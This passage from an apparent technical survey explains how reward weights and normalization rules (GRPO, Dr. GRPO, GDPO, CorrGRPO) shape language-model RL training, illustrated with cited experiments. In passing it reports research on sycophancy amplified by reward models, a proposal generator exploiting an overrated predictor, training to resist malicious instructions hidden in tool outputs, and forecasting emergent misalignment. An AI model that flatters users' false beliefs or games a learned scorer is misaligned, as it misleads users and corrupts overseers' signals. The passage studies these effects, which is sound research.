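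Equal treatment of all components has two side effects that a forecaster can also work out. The first is that normalization magnifies small differences in components that hardly vary. If seven of eight responses follow the format, the one that doesn't gets a normalized format score of −2.65, which strongly discourages a rare mistake. That may be useful when the check is precise, but normalization also magnifies noise. Four responses with quality scores of 0.701, 0.702, 0.703 and 0.704 get the same normalized scores as four with 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Training code usually adds a small constant ε to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, and *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) relies on it for near-constant rewards. This works when every response has the same score, but an ε of 0.000001 has almost no effect on a spread of 0.001.

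The other side effect of switching to per-component normalization is that training moves toward prompts on which the rewards agree. Suppose two components each have a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is −0.98. They almost cancel, so their sum has a standard deviation of only 0.2. GRPO divides by 0.2, which magnifies the remaining differences, and these may be mostly noise, as *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* warns. Per-component normalization leaves the advantages small, about a tenth of the size they would be if the correlation were +0.98.

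The experiments mostly favor per-component normalization. Ye and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to describe images, with equally weighted rewards for correctness, coverage of a reference caption and language quality. The untrained model scored 43.3 on DCScore, a measure of correct and complete description. Normalizing each reward separately raised the score to 52.0, while normalizing their sum lowered it to 38.0 and shortened the captions by about a quarter. Ye and colleagues attribute the drop to fine distinctions that are lost when the rewards are summed. A component with a wide spread could also have dominated the sum, but they don't report the spreads.

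In *LightningRL*, Hu, Jin and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for accuracy, scored −1 or 1, and for writing many tokens at once. Normalizing the two rewards separately produced fewer near-ties between responses and steadier training. They also discarded prompts on which every response was wrong, because those responses could differ only in speed, a problem no normalization rule solves.

### Removing the standard deviation

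*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) introduced Dr. GRPO, which removes two divisions from GRPO, one by the standard deviation of the group's rewards and one by the length of the response. The second division spreads a response's advantage over its tokens. An advantage of −1 comes to −0.01 per token for a wrong answer of 100 tokens but −0.001 for one of 1,000, so GRPO penalizes each token of a wrong answer less when the answer is longer. In the paper's experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on mathematics problems, Dr. GRPO kept responses from growing uncontrollably and made incorrect ones much shorter.

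Removing the standard deviation changes how much each prompt counts, but not the sign or order of the advantages within a group. For a single pass/fail reward and a prompt that the policy solves with probability $p$, the size of the update is proportional to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ with the division (GRPO) and to $p(1-p)$ without it (Dr. GRPO). A prompt with a 50 percent success rate therefore counts 2.3 times as much as one with a 5 percent rate under GRPO, and 5.3 times as much under Dr. GRPO. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* shows that GRPO in effect maximizes the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ over prompts, while Dr. GRPO maximizes the average of $p$. Both averages are highest when the policy solves every prompt, so the two methods differ in how much weight they give each prompt during training.

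As the translation results suggested, dividing by the standard deviation also changes the KL penalty's weight relative to the reward, which would otherwise stay where the developer set it. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) observes that the standard deviation shrinks as a policy concentrates on one answer, which reduces the penalty's relative weight. For a pass/fail reward, the standard deviation is 0.5 when half the responses pass and about 0.1 when 99 percent do, so the penalty's relative weight falls to about a fifth of what it was.

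Some switches between algorithms only rescale the advantages. RLOO, another method, compares each response's reward with the average reward of the others in its group. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, shows that RLOO's advantages equal Dr. GRPO's multiplied by $G/(G-1)$, where $G$ is the number of responses in the group. With four responses, switching from Dr. GRPO to RLOO makes every advantage a third larger.

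With a single reward, removing the divisions may hardly matter. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model on grade-school math for 80 steps. Dr. GRPO reached 52.9 and 54.4 percent accuracy on two random seeds, and ordinary GRPO reached 52.6 percent on one. Dr. GRPO's average gain, about 1.1 points, is smaller than the 1.5-point difference between its own two seeds.

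### A format score of zero

With two rewards, the same removal had a drastic effect in Liu and colleagues' tool-calling experiment. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 4,000 examples for 100 steps, with groups of four responses. The format reward was 1 if the response put its reasoning, tool calls and answer inside the right tags in the right order, and 0 otherwise. The correctness reward, which ranged from −3 to 3, measured how well the tool names, parameter names and values matched the reference. The results below are averages over five runs on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a test of tool use.

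| Training | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.88% | 4.74% |
| GRPO | 30.18% | 76.33% |
| GRPO without the standard deviation | 29.26% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.81% | 80.66% |

GDPO did best on both measures, though its lead was smaller with a 3-billion-parameter model, whose output had the correct format 82.23 percent of the time with GDPO and 81.64 percent with GRPO. The zero for GRPO without the standard deviation is more surprising. Liu and colleagues kept the division by length, so this wasn't full Dr. GRPO.

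A forecaster could have predicted some of this result. Suppose that in one group all four responses are equally correct and two follow the format, so the centered scores are ±0.5. In another group, all four have the same format, but two score 3 for correctness and two score −3, so the centered scores are ±3. GRPO divides each group's scores by their standard deviation, which turns both pairs into ±1, and the two groups count equally. Without that division, the group that differs in correctness counts six times as much, so a forecaster would naturally expect correctness to improve and format to lag. During training, the correctness reward did climb as high as GDPO's, while the format reward didn't improve.

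Results from ordinary GRPO training fit this explanation. *SAW* (2026) plots both rewards for the same kind of tool-calling task, and the correctness reward levels off quickly while the format reward keeps changing. Once correctness stops varying within groups, GRPO's division raises the remaining format differences to full strength, whereas they would stay small without it.

The algebra doesn't explain why the model lost the 4.74 percent format compliance it started with. For that to happen, responses that followed the format probably had to score slightly worse on correctness than the rest. At a compliance rate of 4.74 percent, the format reward has a standard deviation of about 0.21. If the correctness reward had a standard deviation of 2, a correlation between the two rewards below about −0.1 would have been enough to push compliance down. Liu and colleagues don't report the correlation,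 but a developer could have measured it before training.

Chance may explain the rest. If the 4.74 percent rate also held on the training prompts, only about 18 percent of groups of four would have contained any response in the right format. A few unlucky updates could make such responses even rarer. Once they stop appearing, the format reward is zero for every response, so it provides no signal under any normalization rule. Someone who knew all this could have predicted that a result of zero was possible, but not that five runs would average zero. Even under GDPO, the number of steps needed to learn the format varied widely between runs.

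### CorrGRPO and the denominator

Hu and colleagues start from the fact that the variance of a sum equals the sum of all the covariances between its parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(R) = \sum_l \sum_m \mathrm{Cov}(r_l, r_m)$$

where each component's covariance with itself is its variance. GRPO divides by the square root of this sum. In the earlier example, where one of three rewards supplied 91.1 percent of the variance, the sum is 15.55. To keep one component from dominating the denominator, their method, CorrGRPO, replaces each covariance with the corresponding correlation:

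$$A_j = \frac{R_j - \mathrm{mean}(R)}{\sqrt{\sum_l \sum_m \rho_{lm}}}$$

In the example, the correlations add up to 5.39, so the denominator falls from 3.94 to 2.32 and every advantage becomes 1.70 times larger. The numerator hasn't changed, so the third reward still determines which responses the update favors. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that within a group, CorrGRPO only rescales GRPO's advantages. The factor differs between prompts, so the rule changes how much each prompt counts and shifts the balance between the advantages and the KL penalty.

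CorrGRPO is in some ways closer to Dr. GRPO than to GRPO. With a single reward, the only correlation in the denominator is 1, so the advantage is the centered score. If a developer doubles all the components, the advantages double.

Hu and colleagues' coding experiments used seven rewards in all. The table gives the average share of problems solved on four coding benchmarks.

| Parameters | Untrained | GRPO | GDPO | CorrGRPO |
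|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 23.84% | 25.96% | 25.95% | 28.05% |
| 1.5 billion | 32.48% | 35.59% | 35.40% | 36.39% |
| 3 billion | 41.93% | 43.29% | 43.41% | 45.56% |
| 7 billion | 47.64% | 47.28% | 48.88% | 51.49% |

GDPO differs from GRPO by less than 0.2 points at three of the four sizes, even though the arithmetic is very different. Liu and colleagues' own coding experiment, which rewarded passing tests, staying short and avoiding bugs, had a similar result. Models trained with GDPO and GRPO passed nearly the same share of tests on all four benchmarks. Most of the difference was in the other two rewards, so a forecast based on the test pass rate alone would have missed it. With GDPO, the rate of overlong responses was 3 to 4 points lower and the rate of bugs was 1 to 2 points lower.

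CorrGRPO had the highest average at every model size, but the cause is uncertain. The comparison has no version that only centers the rewards, so it can't separate the benefit of using correlations from the benefit of no longer dividing by the standard deviation. Changes unrelated to correlations also helped. At 7 billion parameters, CISPO and DAPO, two GRPO variants that change how the algorithm limits large updates, reached 50.30 and 50.68 percent without CorrGRPO. Adding CorrGRPO's denominator to GDPO lowered the average from 48.88 to 48.21 percent.

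In a second experiment, the model was rewarded for completing a user's task and for resisting malicious instructions hidden in tool outputs. Both rewards were 0 or 1, so neither could dominate by having a larger scale. CorrGRPO still raised the 3-billion-parameter model's combined score on one benchmark from 60.13 to 89.62 percent, a gain too large for a problem with scale to explain. The score for an 8-billion-parameter model fell slightly, from 80.26 to 79.62.

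The third experiment was on tool calling, with rewards much like those of Liu and colleagues. CorrGRPO increased the number of fully correct calls for all three models, but only by three, one and one out of 71 test examples. The experiment is more informative about the zero. CorrGRPO doesn't divide by the total's standard deviation either, yet its models named the right function over 93 percent of the time, which requires putting the call inside the right tags. The models were larger, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and Hu and colleagues split correctness into three components. When the three rise and fall together, their correlations add up to 9 and the denominator is 3. A group with centered correctness scores of ±3 then gets ±1, while a group that varies only in format keeps its ±0.5. The correctness group therefore counts twice as much as the format group, compared with up to six times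 as much in Liu and colleagues' run.

Splitting a reward into parts doesn't affect GRPO or centering alone, because the total stays the same. But under per-component normalization, three parts that move together and each have a weight of 1 count three times as much as the single reward they replaced.

### Weights on individual tokens

A weight can also apply to only some of a response's tokens, which makes the order of operations matter even more. Chauhan, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *When the API Speaks the Wrong Language*, trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to make function calls for users who write in Spanish. Before this training, the model often chose the right function but filled in its arguments in English. To correct this, they tripled the reward on the tokens that make up argument values. They tried the change with GRPO and with PPO, an older algorithm that trains an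 extra network to estimate the expected reward.

| Algorithm | Weight on argument tokens | Arguments in the right language | Fully correct calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 1 | 74.04% | 55.32% |
| GRPO | 3 | 77.74% | 55.89% |
| PPO | 1 | 71.08% | 45.40% |
| PPO | 3 | 50.81% | 25.85% |

The same edit helped one algorithm and badly damaged the other. Chauhan and colleagues blame PPO's batch-wide normalization.

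For example, a batch might contain two responses, one with a reward of 2 and the other with a reward of 1, each with three ordinary tokens and one argument token. Without extra weight on the argument tokens, the batch mean is 1.5 and every token of the better response gets an advantage of +0.5. If the argument tokens' rewards are tripled before centering, the token rewards are 2, 2, 2 and 6 for the better response and 1, 1, 1 and 3 for the other. The mean rises to 2.25, so the ordinary tokens of the better response get −0.25, and training would make most of that response less probable. If the rewards were centered before the tripling, every token of the better response would keep a positive advantage.

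This explanation remains a guess. PPO's value network would learn to predict higher rewards on argument tokens, which would remove some of the shift. To test their explanation, Chauhan and colleagues would need to run PPO with a different normalization rule, which they didn't do.

### Which consequences are certain

For a fixed table of scores, the new advantages and every entry in the table of rules are certain. GRPO, centering alone and CorrGRPO all give positive advantages to the same responses to a prompt, so switching among them can only change how much each prompt counts and how strongly the KL penalty holds the policy back. Per-component normalization, however, can reverse a preference. Before adopting it, a developer can recompute the advantages from saved scores and count how many change sign. The responses whose advantages change sign are worth reading because they show what the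 new rule will encourage.

The effect on the trained model depends on the run, because the spreads and correlations change as the policy changes. Even a step that looks harmless in the algebra can matter. GDPO's batch-wide division scales every advantage in a batch by the same factor, yet some runs failed to converge when Liu and colleagues removed it. A more extreme case is the zero for format, where a change preserved every preference within a group but the model ended up never following the format.

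Developers can make the algebra hold for longer by freezing the statistics, as Ichihara and colleagues did for translation. *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) freezes statistics computed from the starting policy's responses on a validation set, to avoid the unstable updates that occur when the statistics swing as the policy changes. Freezing also makes forecasting easier, because each component then has a fixed weight equal to its nominal weight divided by its initial standard deviation. The trade-off between components within the total stays the same throughout the run, but a component still loses its influence if its scores stop varying.

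## Reading weights as exchange rates, and how often designers misjudge them

A developer can check a set of weights before sampling any responses. The weights determine how much of one reward component makes up for a loss in another, so they work like exchange rates. If component 1 falls by $\Delta_1$ and component 2 rises by $\Delta_2$, the composite reward stays the same when

$$w_1\,\Delta_1 = w_2\,\Delta_2$$

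With the earlier weights of 1 for correctness and 0.5 for brevity, a correct answer is worth two points of brevity, more than any answer can score. At a brevity weight of 2, it is worth only half a point, so the short wrong answer got the higher reward.

Most people find such ratios hard to judge in the abstract. It is easier to write down pairs of outcomes whose ranking nobody would dispute, score both outcomes with the actual reward code, and look for pairs ranked in the wrong order. If a pair is ranked correctly, the developer can change one weight until the two totals are equal. The distance from the current weight to this point of indifference shows how far the weight can move before the ranking reverses.

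### The price of a passing program

The coding reward that Hu and colleagues used to test CorrGRPO is a good example because it has seven parts. The table gives its scores for two invented programs. One nearly copies the reference solution but has a bug that makes it fail a test. The other is correct but takes a different approach.

| Component | Maximum | Near-copy with a bug | Correct original |
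|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the format | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Has valid syntax | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Compiles | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Runs without errors | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Passes every test | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Resembles the reference solution | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0 or more |
| Runs faster than the reference | 0.20 | 0 | 0 or more |
| Total | 1.50 | 0.69 | At least 1.00 |

The correct program wins, but its margin can be as small as 0.31, about half the expected 0.60. The resemblance score compares the structure of the two programs and ignores names and literal values, so a copy whose only fault is a 0 where the reference has a 1 gets the full 0.30 for resemblance. If the correct program has nothing in common with the reference, the faulty copy wins once the resemblance weight passes about 0.62.

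The value of passing also depends on the alternative. A program that crashes loses the 0.25 for running as well as the 0.60 for passing, so passing is worth 0.85 more than crashing. Halving a correct program's running time adds 0.10 to the reward, but a rewrite that does this gains nothing overall if it also lowers the resemblance score by a third.

The test becomes more revealing when an outcome is uncertain. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, compare a safe option B with a gamble that ends well (C) or badly (A). If G is the total score and p is the chance that the gamble ends well, the two options are equal when

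$$G(B) = p\,G(C) + (1-p)\,G(A)$$

For the coding reward, let B be the buggy near-copy at 0.69. The gamble is an original program that scores 1.00 if it passes and 0.40 if it runs but fails a test. The break-even probability p is 0.29/0.60, or 48 percent. An original program with a 40 percent chance of being correct therefore has a lower expected score than a copy that is certain to be wrong. Without the resemblance reward, any chance of passing would be enough. Real programs usually share some structure with the reference, which lowers the threshold. If the original program's resemblance score is 0.5, the threshold is about 23 percent.

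These exchange rates hold under GRPO's usual rule, which keeps the totals in the same order. In the plain sum, passing is always worth 2 points of resemblance (0.60/0.30), which is more than the scale allows. Under per-component normalization, the rates vary from prompt to prompt with the components' standard deviations. If four of eight programs pass and resemblance has a standard deviation of 0.1, passing adds 0.60/0.5 = 1.2 to the advantage and a full point of resemblance adds 0.30/0.1 = 3, so passing is worth only 0.4 points of resemblance. If one of eight passes and resemblance has a standard deviation of 0.2, passing is worth 1.2 points. A developer who uses per-component normalization has to run the test on saved groups of responses, because the weights alone don't determine the exchange rate.

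### Driving rewards that favor a crash

Knox and colleagues applied the test to published research on self-driving cars. They reviewed 19 papers and could score simple trips under nine of the reward functions. Seven of the nine gave a higher score to a car that drives well but crashes halfway to its destination than to one that stays parked.

The weights in a driving reward determine how often a car can crash before the reward favors leaving it parked. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a completed trip scores 10, staying parked scores 0 and a crash scores −50. Five completed trips cancel a crash, so the penalty is less severe than it looks. If each trip is 10 kilometers long and crashes happen halfway, driving breaks even with parking at one crash every 55 kilometers. Moving that point to one crash every 100,000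 kilometers would require a penalty of about 100,000 points.

Even the strictest of the nine published rewards would have favored driving over parking for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues roughly estimate a drunk American aged 16 or 17 does. Only one of the nine was for a racing game, where real-world standards don't apply.

Designers might defend a low crash penalty as a training aid, since a beginner crashes so often that a realistic penalty could teach it never to move. Knox and colleagues reply that designers can start from a better policy or raise the penalty gradually during training. They also asked how the weights were chosen. All eight teams that described their process had tuned the reward by trial and error until the trained car behaved acceptably. Such tuning can produce a satisfactory policy with weights far from anyone's actual values.

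### Experts in a small test world

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues gave 30 people with reinforcement learning experience, mostly graduate students, an hour to train an agent in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent's task was to avoid being hungry for as many of its 200 steps as possible, but it could eat only when it wasn't thirsty, and it had a 10 percent chance of becoming thirsty at each step. Participants designed the reward by choosing four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

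Sixteen of the 30 (53 percent) submitted a reward whose best policy failed at the task in at least one layout of the grid. When food and water were in adjacent corners, 83 percent of the rewards worked, compared with 47 percent when the two were in opposite corners. A designer who checked only layouts with food and water in adjacent corners would have missed many of the faults.

Most participants ranked the four states from best to worst and gave each a number to match. One gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. The best policy under these numbers is to stay at the water and drink forever, even though the ranking looks sensible. The agent collects 0.3 on most steps there, while a trip to the food risks a long walk back at −1 per step. The participant had compared the states at single moments, without accounting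 for how the rewards add up over time, which is the total the agent maximizes.

This mistake doesn't apply directly to language models, which usually get one score for a whole response. The 53 percent figure is therefore good evidence that trained people misread simple rewards, but a poor estimate of how often they would misread a weighted sum like the coding reward.

Muslimani and colleagues later tested whether comparing preferences helps, by having 11 practitioners choose between pairs of rewards for the same grid task. When participants saw only the reward functions, they picked the one that trained the better agent 65 percent of the time, and about half of them did no better than guessing. They chose correctly 93 percent of the time when they also saw a score for how closely each reward's ranking of 12 sample runs matched an expert's. The score is the number of pairs of runs ranked the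 same way minus the number ranked the opposite way, divided by the total number of pairs, with an adjustment for ties. This help was unusually good because the expert's ranking came from the true measure of success, whereas in real projects someone has to produce that ranking by hand.

Setting weights from scratch is harder than choosing between two finished rewards. In Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, another 11 practitioners tuned eight weights for a simulated moon lander. All could see the total reward for both runs in each of 15 pairs, along with the expert's preference, so they could have done the test by hand. Six also saw the agreement score. Landers trained on those six participants' rewards landed on the pad 63 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for the other five. The groups were very small, and results varied widely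 within them. Even with the score, participants adjusted the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 times without it.

### Why training may not follow the ranking

The indifference test shows which outcome has the higher score, but training may not produce that outcome. Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 different rewards for the grid task and ranked the rewards by how well the agents did. They then changed one training setting, such as the learning rate or how heavily the algorithm discounts future rewards, and ranked them again. Each reward's exchange rates stayed the same, but the rankings were barely correlated (0.04 to 0.12). Changing only the discount setting made agents trained on one reward do about five to twenty times better. These were small agents learning from scratch, and a language model that starts with useful abilities may be less sensitive to such changes.

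A language model can't be rewarded for a response it never writes, however high that response would score. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), forecasts of how behaviors change during reinforcement learning are more accurate when they combine a behavior's advantage under the reward with how common it is at the start of training.

This can happen with the coding reward. The smallest untrained model in Hu and colleagues' experiments passed every test on 1.8 percent of problems. If it had that chance on every training problem, only about 13 percent of groups of eight would contain a correct program. In the other groups, the update would favor programs that run and resemble the reference. The reward ranks every correct program above every wrong one, but most of the training signal would come from comparisons between wrong ones. This is consistent with the earlier results for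 this model, in which GRPO improved its rate of running without errors far more than its rate of passing.

### Language models as designers and forecasters

Developers increasingly ask language models to choose the weights. In *ERFSL* (2026), a language model proposes five sets of weights that put the components on the same scale, then adjusts them after reading summaries of the training logs. *MLREF* (2026) warns that a language model working alone gives inconsistent weights from one round to the next, and combines the model's judgment with the measured correlation between each component and the agent's performance.

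In *Self-correcting Reward Shaping via Language Models for Reinforcement Learning Agents in Games* (2025), a language model and a human expert received the same information after each round of training and returned new weights. The expert made larger changes, and the agent's performance varied more between rounds. With the expert's weights, the agent had no successes at first but improved quickly. Both the model and the expert were correcting weights after seeing the results, which is easier than getting them right in advance.

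*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares six methods that automate this loop, mostly for simulated robots. In one round of Eureka, one of the six, a language model wrote eight rewards for a button-pressing task. The resulting robots' success rates ranged from 0 to 89 percent, and Eureka had to train a policy on each reward to find out how well it worked. Most of the rewards were weighted sums, and later rounds mainly retuned the coefficients, with diminishing returns.

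A separate line of research tests how well language models predict the result of a training run. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) showed models the first 20 percent of a run, along with its settings, description and code, and asked them to forecast the rest. A score of 0 is no better than repeating the last observed value, and 1 is perfect. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.70 on the loss curves of pretraining runs but only 0.43 on curves from reinforcement learning, where the best curve-fitting method in the main comparison scored 0.13. Knowing what the run was meant to do helped Claude Opus 5, whose reinforcement learning score fell to 0.33 without the description and code.

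In another test, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol predicted which of two pretraining runs would end with the lower loss when one included a code change that had not yet taken effect. Both were right on all 36 pairs. GPT-5.6 Sol predicted that the change would raise the loss by 0.098, close to the measured 0.116. But all 36 pairs tested the same change, which froze one part of the network early in training, with different settings and random seeds. The result therefore shows only that the models predicted the effects of one intervention well. In groups of related reinforcement learning runs, choosing a run by the models' forecasts was no better than choosing the one that was ahead 20 percent of the way through. No method reliably identified runs that were going to fail.

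Forecasts of behavior are at an earlier stage. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) introduces a benchmark for predicting, before fine-tuning, whether a dataset will make a model broadly misaligned. It covers only supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate examples, on datasets of 1,000 examples each. None of these forecasting tests isolates a change in reward weights, so they are indirect evidence about whether a language model could predict the effect of such a change.

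Language models choose better changes when they can see measured results. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-6-sol to propose changes to the architecture or training recipe of other language models. For models that write text one token at a time, 52.5 percent of its proposals made the result worse. That fell to 29.6 percent when it could read the results of 300 earlier experiments. The researchers also used a language model to predict the gain from each proposal, and trained a second model to write proposals with high predicted gains. The predictor's rankings were informative at first, but training favored proposals that it overrated. When its records of past results stayed fixed, its rankings ended up worse than random. Running some of the highest-rated proposals and adding their results to the records largely prevented this decline.

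## Estimating the direction and size of a shift from existing samples

A developer can use saved responses from the current policy to estimate how a new weight will change any behavior, including behaviors that no reward component measures. The estimate starts from a formula for the best policy under the training objective and assumes that training reaches that policy.

### The best policy for a given weighting

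For each prompt, the policy that maximizes the average composite reward minus the KL penalty is

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_i w_i r_i(y)\Big)$$

where $Z$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The formula multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by a factor that grows exponentially with the composite reward. At β = 0.1, an extra 0.1 points multiplies a response's odds by $e$, or about 2.7.

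*Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives a short proof. Taking logarithms of the formula shows that the composite reward $R(y)$ equals $\beta \log(\pi^*(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)) + \beta \log Z$. Substituting this into the objective for any policy $\pi$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[R] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

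The first term on the right is the same for every policy. The divergence in the second term is zero if $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$ and positive otherwise, so $\pi^*$ is the only maximizer. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, traces this result through statistical physics and control theory, and notes that researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

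To apply the formula to the four answers in the earlier mathematics example, suppose the reference model gives each answer a probability of one quarter, correctness has weight 1, and β is 0.5.

| Answer | Best policy, brevity weight 0.5 | Best policy, brevity weight 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Right, long | 23.7% | 1.6% |
| Right, short | 64.4% | 86.5% |
| Wrong, short | 8.7% | 11.7% |
| Wrong, long | 3.2% | 0.2% |

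At the higher weight, the short wrong answer becomes more probable than the long correct one, as expected from the advantages. But total accuracy is 88.1 percent in both columns. Half of the reference model's answers are right at either length, so favoring short answers doesn't make wrong answers more likely overall. A reversed preference between two responses is therefore not enough to predict a loss of accuracy.

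### The covariance formula

Raising weight $w_i$ by a small amount δ multiplies each response's probability by $\exp(\delta r_i/\beta)$, apart from the constant that makes the total 1. For small δ, this is close to multiplying it by $1 + \delta(r_i - \mathbb{E}[r_i])/\beta$. If $b$ is any number that someone can assign to a response, its average therefore changes at the rate

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[b]}{\partial w_i} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(b, r_i)}{\beta}$$

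The forecaster computes the covariance across responses to the same prompt, under the best policy for the current weights, and then averages it over prompts. This covariance compares two finished policies, whereas the earlier covariance with the advantage predicted the next training step.

The score $b$ can be any measure of a response, not only a reward component. It can be the response's length, a judge's rating of its tone, or 1 if it states its assumptions and 0 if it doesn't. Estimating the shift requires scoring the existing samples on $b$, but not training a model. For a yes-or-no behavior that appears in a fraction $p$ of responses, the covariance equals $p(1-p)$ times the gap in average reward between responses with and without it. Suppose 40 percent of responses state their assumptions, and these score 0.3 lower on brevity, on average, than the rest. At β = 0.1, raising the brevity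 weight by 0.05 should lower that 40 percent by 0.24 × 0.3 × 0.05/0.1, or 3.6 percentage points.

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) applied this reasoning to sycophancy, the tendency to endorse a user's false belief. For each prompt containing such a belief, they sampled 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the error, then scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts, the agreeing responses scored higher on average. The researchers then sampled new responses from another model and kept the one with the highest reward for each prompt. As they sampled more responses per prompt, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others.

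The prediction and the outcome both use the same kind of reward score, so some agreement was expected. Still, the gap in averages predicted which responses would win at the top of the range, and the prediction also carried over from one model's responses to another's. The experiment tested only the direction of the change, and it selected among responses instead of training a model with a new weight.

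The formula can also be run backward to find the weight that cancels a side effect. Shapira and colleagues show that a penalty λ on each agreeing response holds sycophancy at the reference model's level if

$$\lambda = \beta \log \frac{m_1}{m_0}$$

where $m_1$ is the average of $\exp(R/\beta)$ among the reference model's agreeing responses and $m_0$ is the average among the rest. No penalty is needed if $m_1$ is the smaller. If $m_1$ is 1.5 times $m_0$ and β is 0.1, the penalty is 0.04. They derive this correction without testing it, and it depends on a detector of agreement that keeps working once a policy trains against it.

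### The one general guarantee

The earlier argument about brevity, that raising one weight alone cannot lower that component's average at the exact optimum, has a short general proof. Let $m(\pi)$ be the component's average under policy $\pi$, and let $C(\pi)$ be the rest of the objective, including the other components and the KL penalty. Suppose $\pi$ is best at weight $w$ and $\pi'$ is best at a higher weight $w'$. Each policy does at least as well as the other under its own weight:

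$$w\,m(\pi) + C(\pi) \;\ge\; w\,m(\pi') + C(\pi')$$

$$w'\,m(\pi') + C(\pi') \;\ge\; w'\,m(\pi) + C(\pi)$$

Adding the two inequalities cancels every $C$ and leaves

$$(w' - w)\,\big(m(\pi') - m(\pi)\big) \;\ge\; 0$$

Since $w' - w$ is positive, $m(\pi')$ is at least $m(\pi)$. The proof requires no assumption about $C$, so it also holds without a KL penalty and for the best policy that a particular network can represent. Real training runs can still violate this inequality.

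The guarantee no longer holds if the code rescales the weights to add up to 1, because raising one weight then lowers the others. Suppose the first component is always ten times the second, and their weights are $1-w$ and $w$. Raising $w$ from 0 to 1 cuts the total reward to a tenth relative to the KL penalty. The policy moves back toward the reference model, and the average of each component falls, even though the second component's weight went up.

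### How far a set of samples can reach

Suppose a component has a standard deviation of 0.5 among responses to the same prompt, response length has a standard deviation of 200 tokens, and their correlation is 0.6. The covariance is 0.6 × 0.5 × 200 = 60. At β = 0.1, length should grow by 60 / 0.1 = 600 tokens per unit of weight, so it should grow by 30 tokens if the weight rises by 0.05 and by 300 if the weight rises by 0.5.

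The second forecast extends a straight line a long way. For a large change, the exact method is to reweight the samples. Each response gets the weight $v = \exp(\Delta w\, r_i/\beta)$, where $\Delta w$ is the planned change, and the forecast for $b$ is the weighted average

$$\frac{\sum_j v_j b_j}{\sum_j v_j}$$

This assumes nothing about the shape of the scores, but a few high-scoring responses can end up with nearly all the weight. The usual measure of the damage is the effective sample size, $(\sum v_j)^2 / \sum v_j^2$, which equals the number of samples when all the weights are equal. If the component's scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma_i$, its expected value for $N$ samples is approximately

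$$N \exp(-s^2), \qquad s = \frac{\Delta w\,\sigma_i}{\beta}$$

where $s$ is the number of standard deviations by which the component's average rises. The table applies this to 10,000 responses to one prompt. It also gives an approximate standard error for the reweighted forecast of length, assuming that length is normally distributed too.

| Increase in weight | Predicted extra tokens | Effective sample size | Standard error, tokens |
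|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 30 | 9,394 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 60 | 7,788 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 120 | 3,679 | 4 |
| 0.3 | 180 | 1,054 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 300 | 19 | 82 |

For an increase of 0.5, the average response under the new policy would score 2.5 standard deviations above the old average. Only about 62 of the 10,000 samples score that high, and the reweighted forecast depends mostly on them. The covariance formula uses all the samples, so its estimate of 300 still looks precise, but that precision depends on assuming that the relationship stays linear where there is hardly any data.

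That assumption can be badly wrong. A pass/fail component that half the responses pass also has a standard deviation of 0.5. With the same correlation, passing responses are 240 tokens longer than failing ones on average. Raising the weight by 0.5 lifts the pass rate from 50 to 99.3 percent, so length grows by 0.493 × 240, or about 118 tokens instead of 300. The existing samples cover this shift much better because half of them already pass, and the effective sample size is about 5,070. For a weight increase of 0.05, the pass/fail forecast is 29 tokens, almost the same as the linear one.

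Reward model scores may be closer to a normal distribution. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) scored 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model with the Starling reward model and found that the scores were roughly normal, with some left skew.

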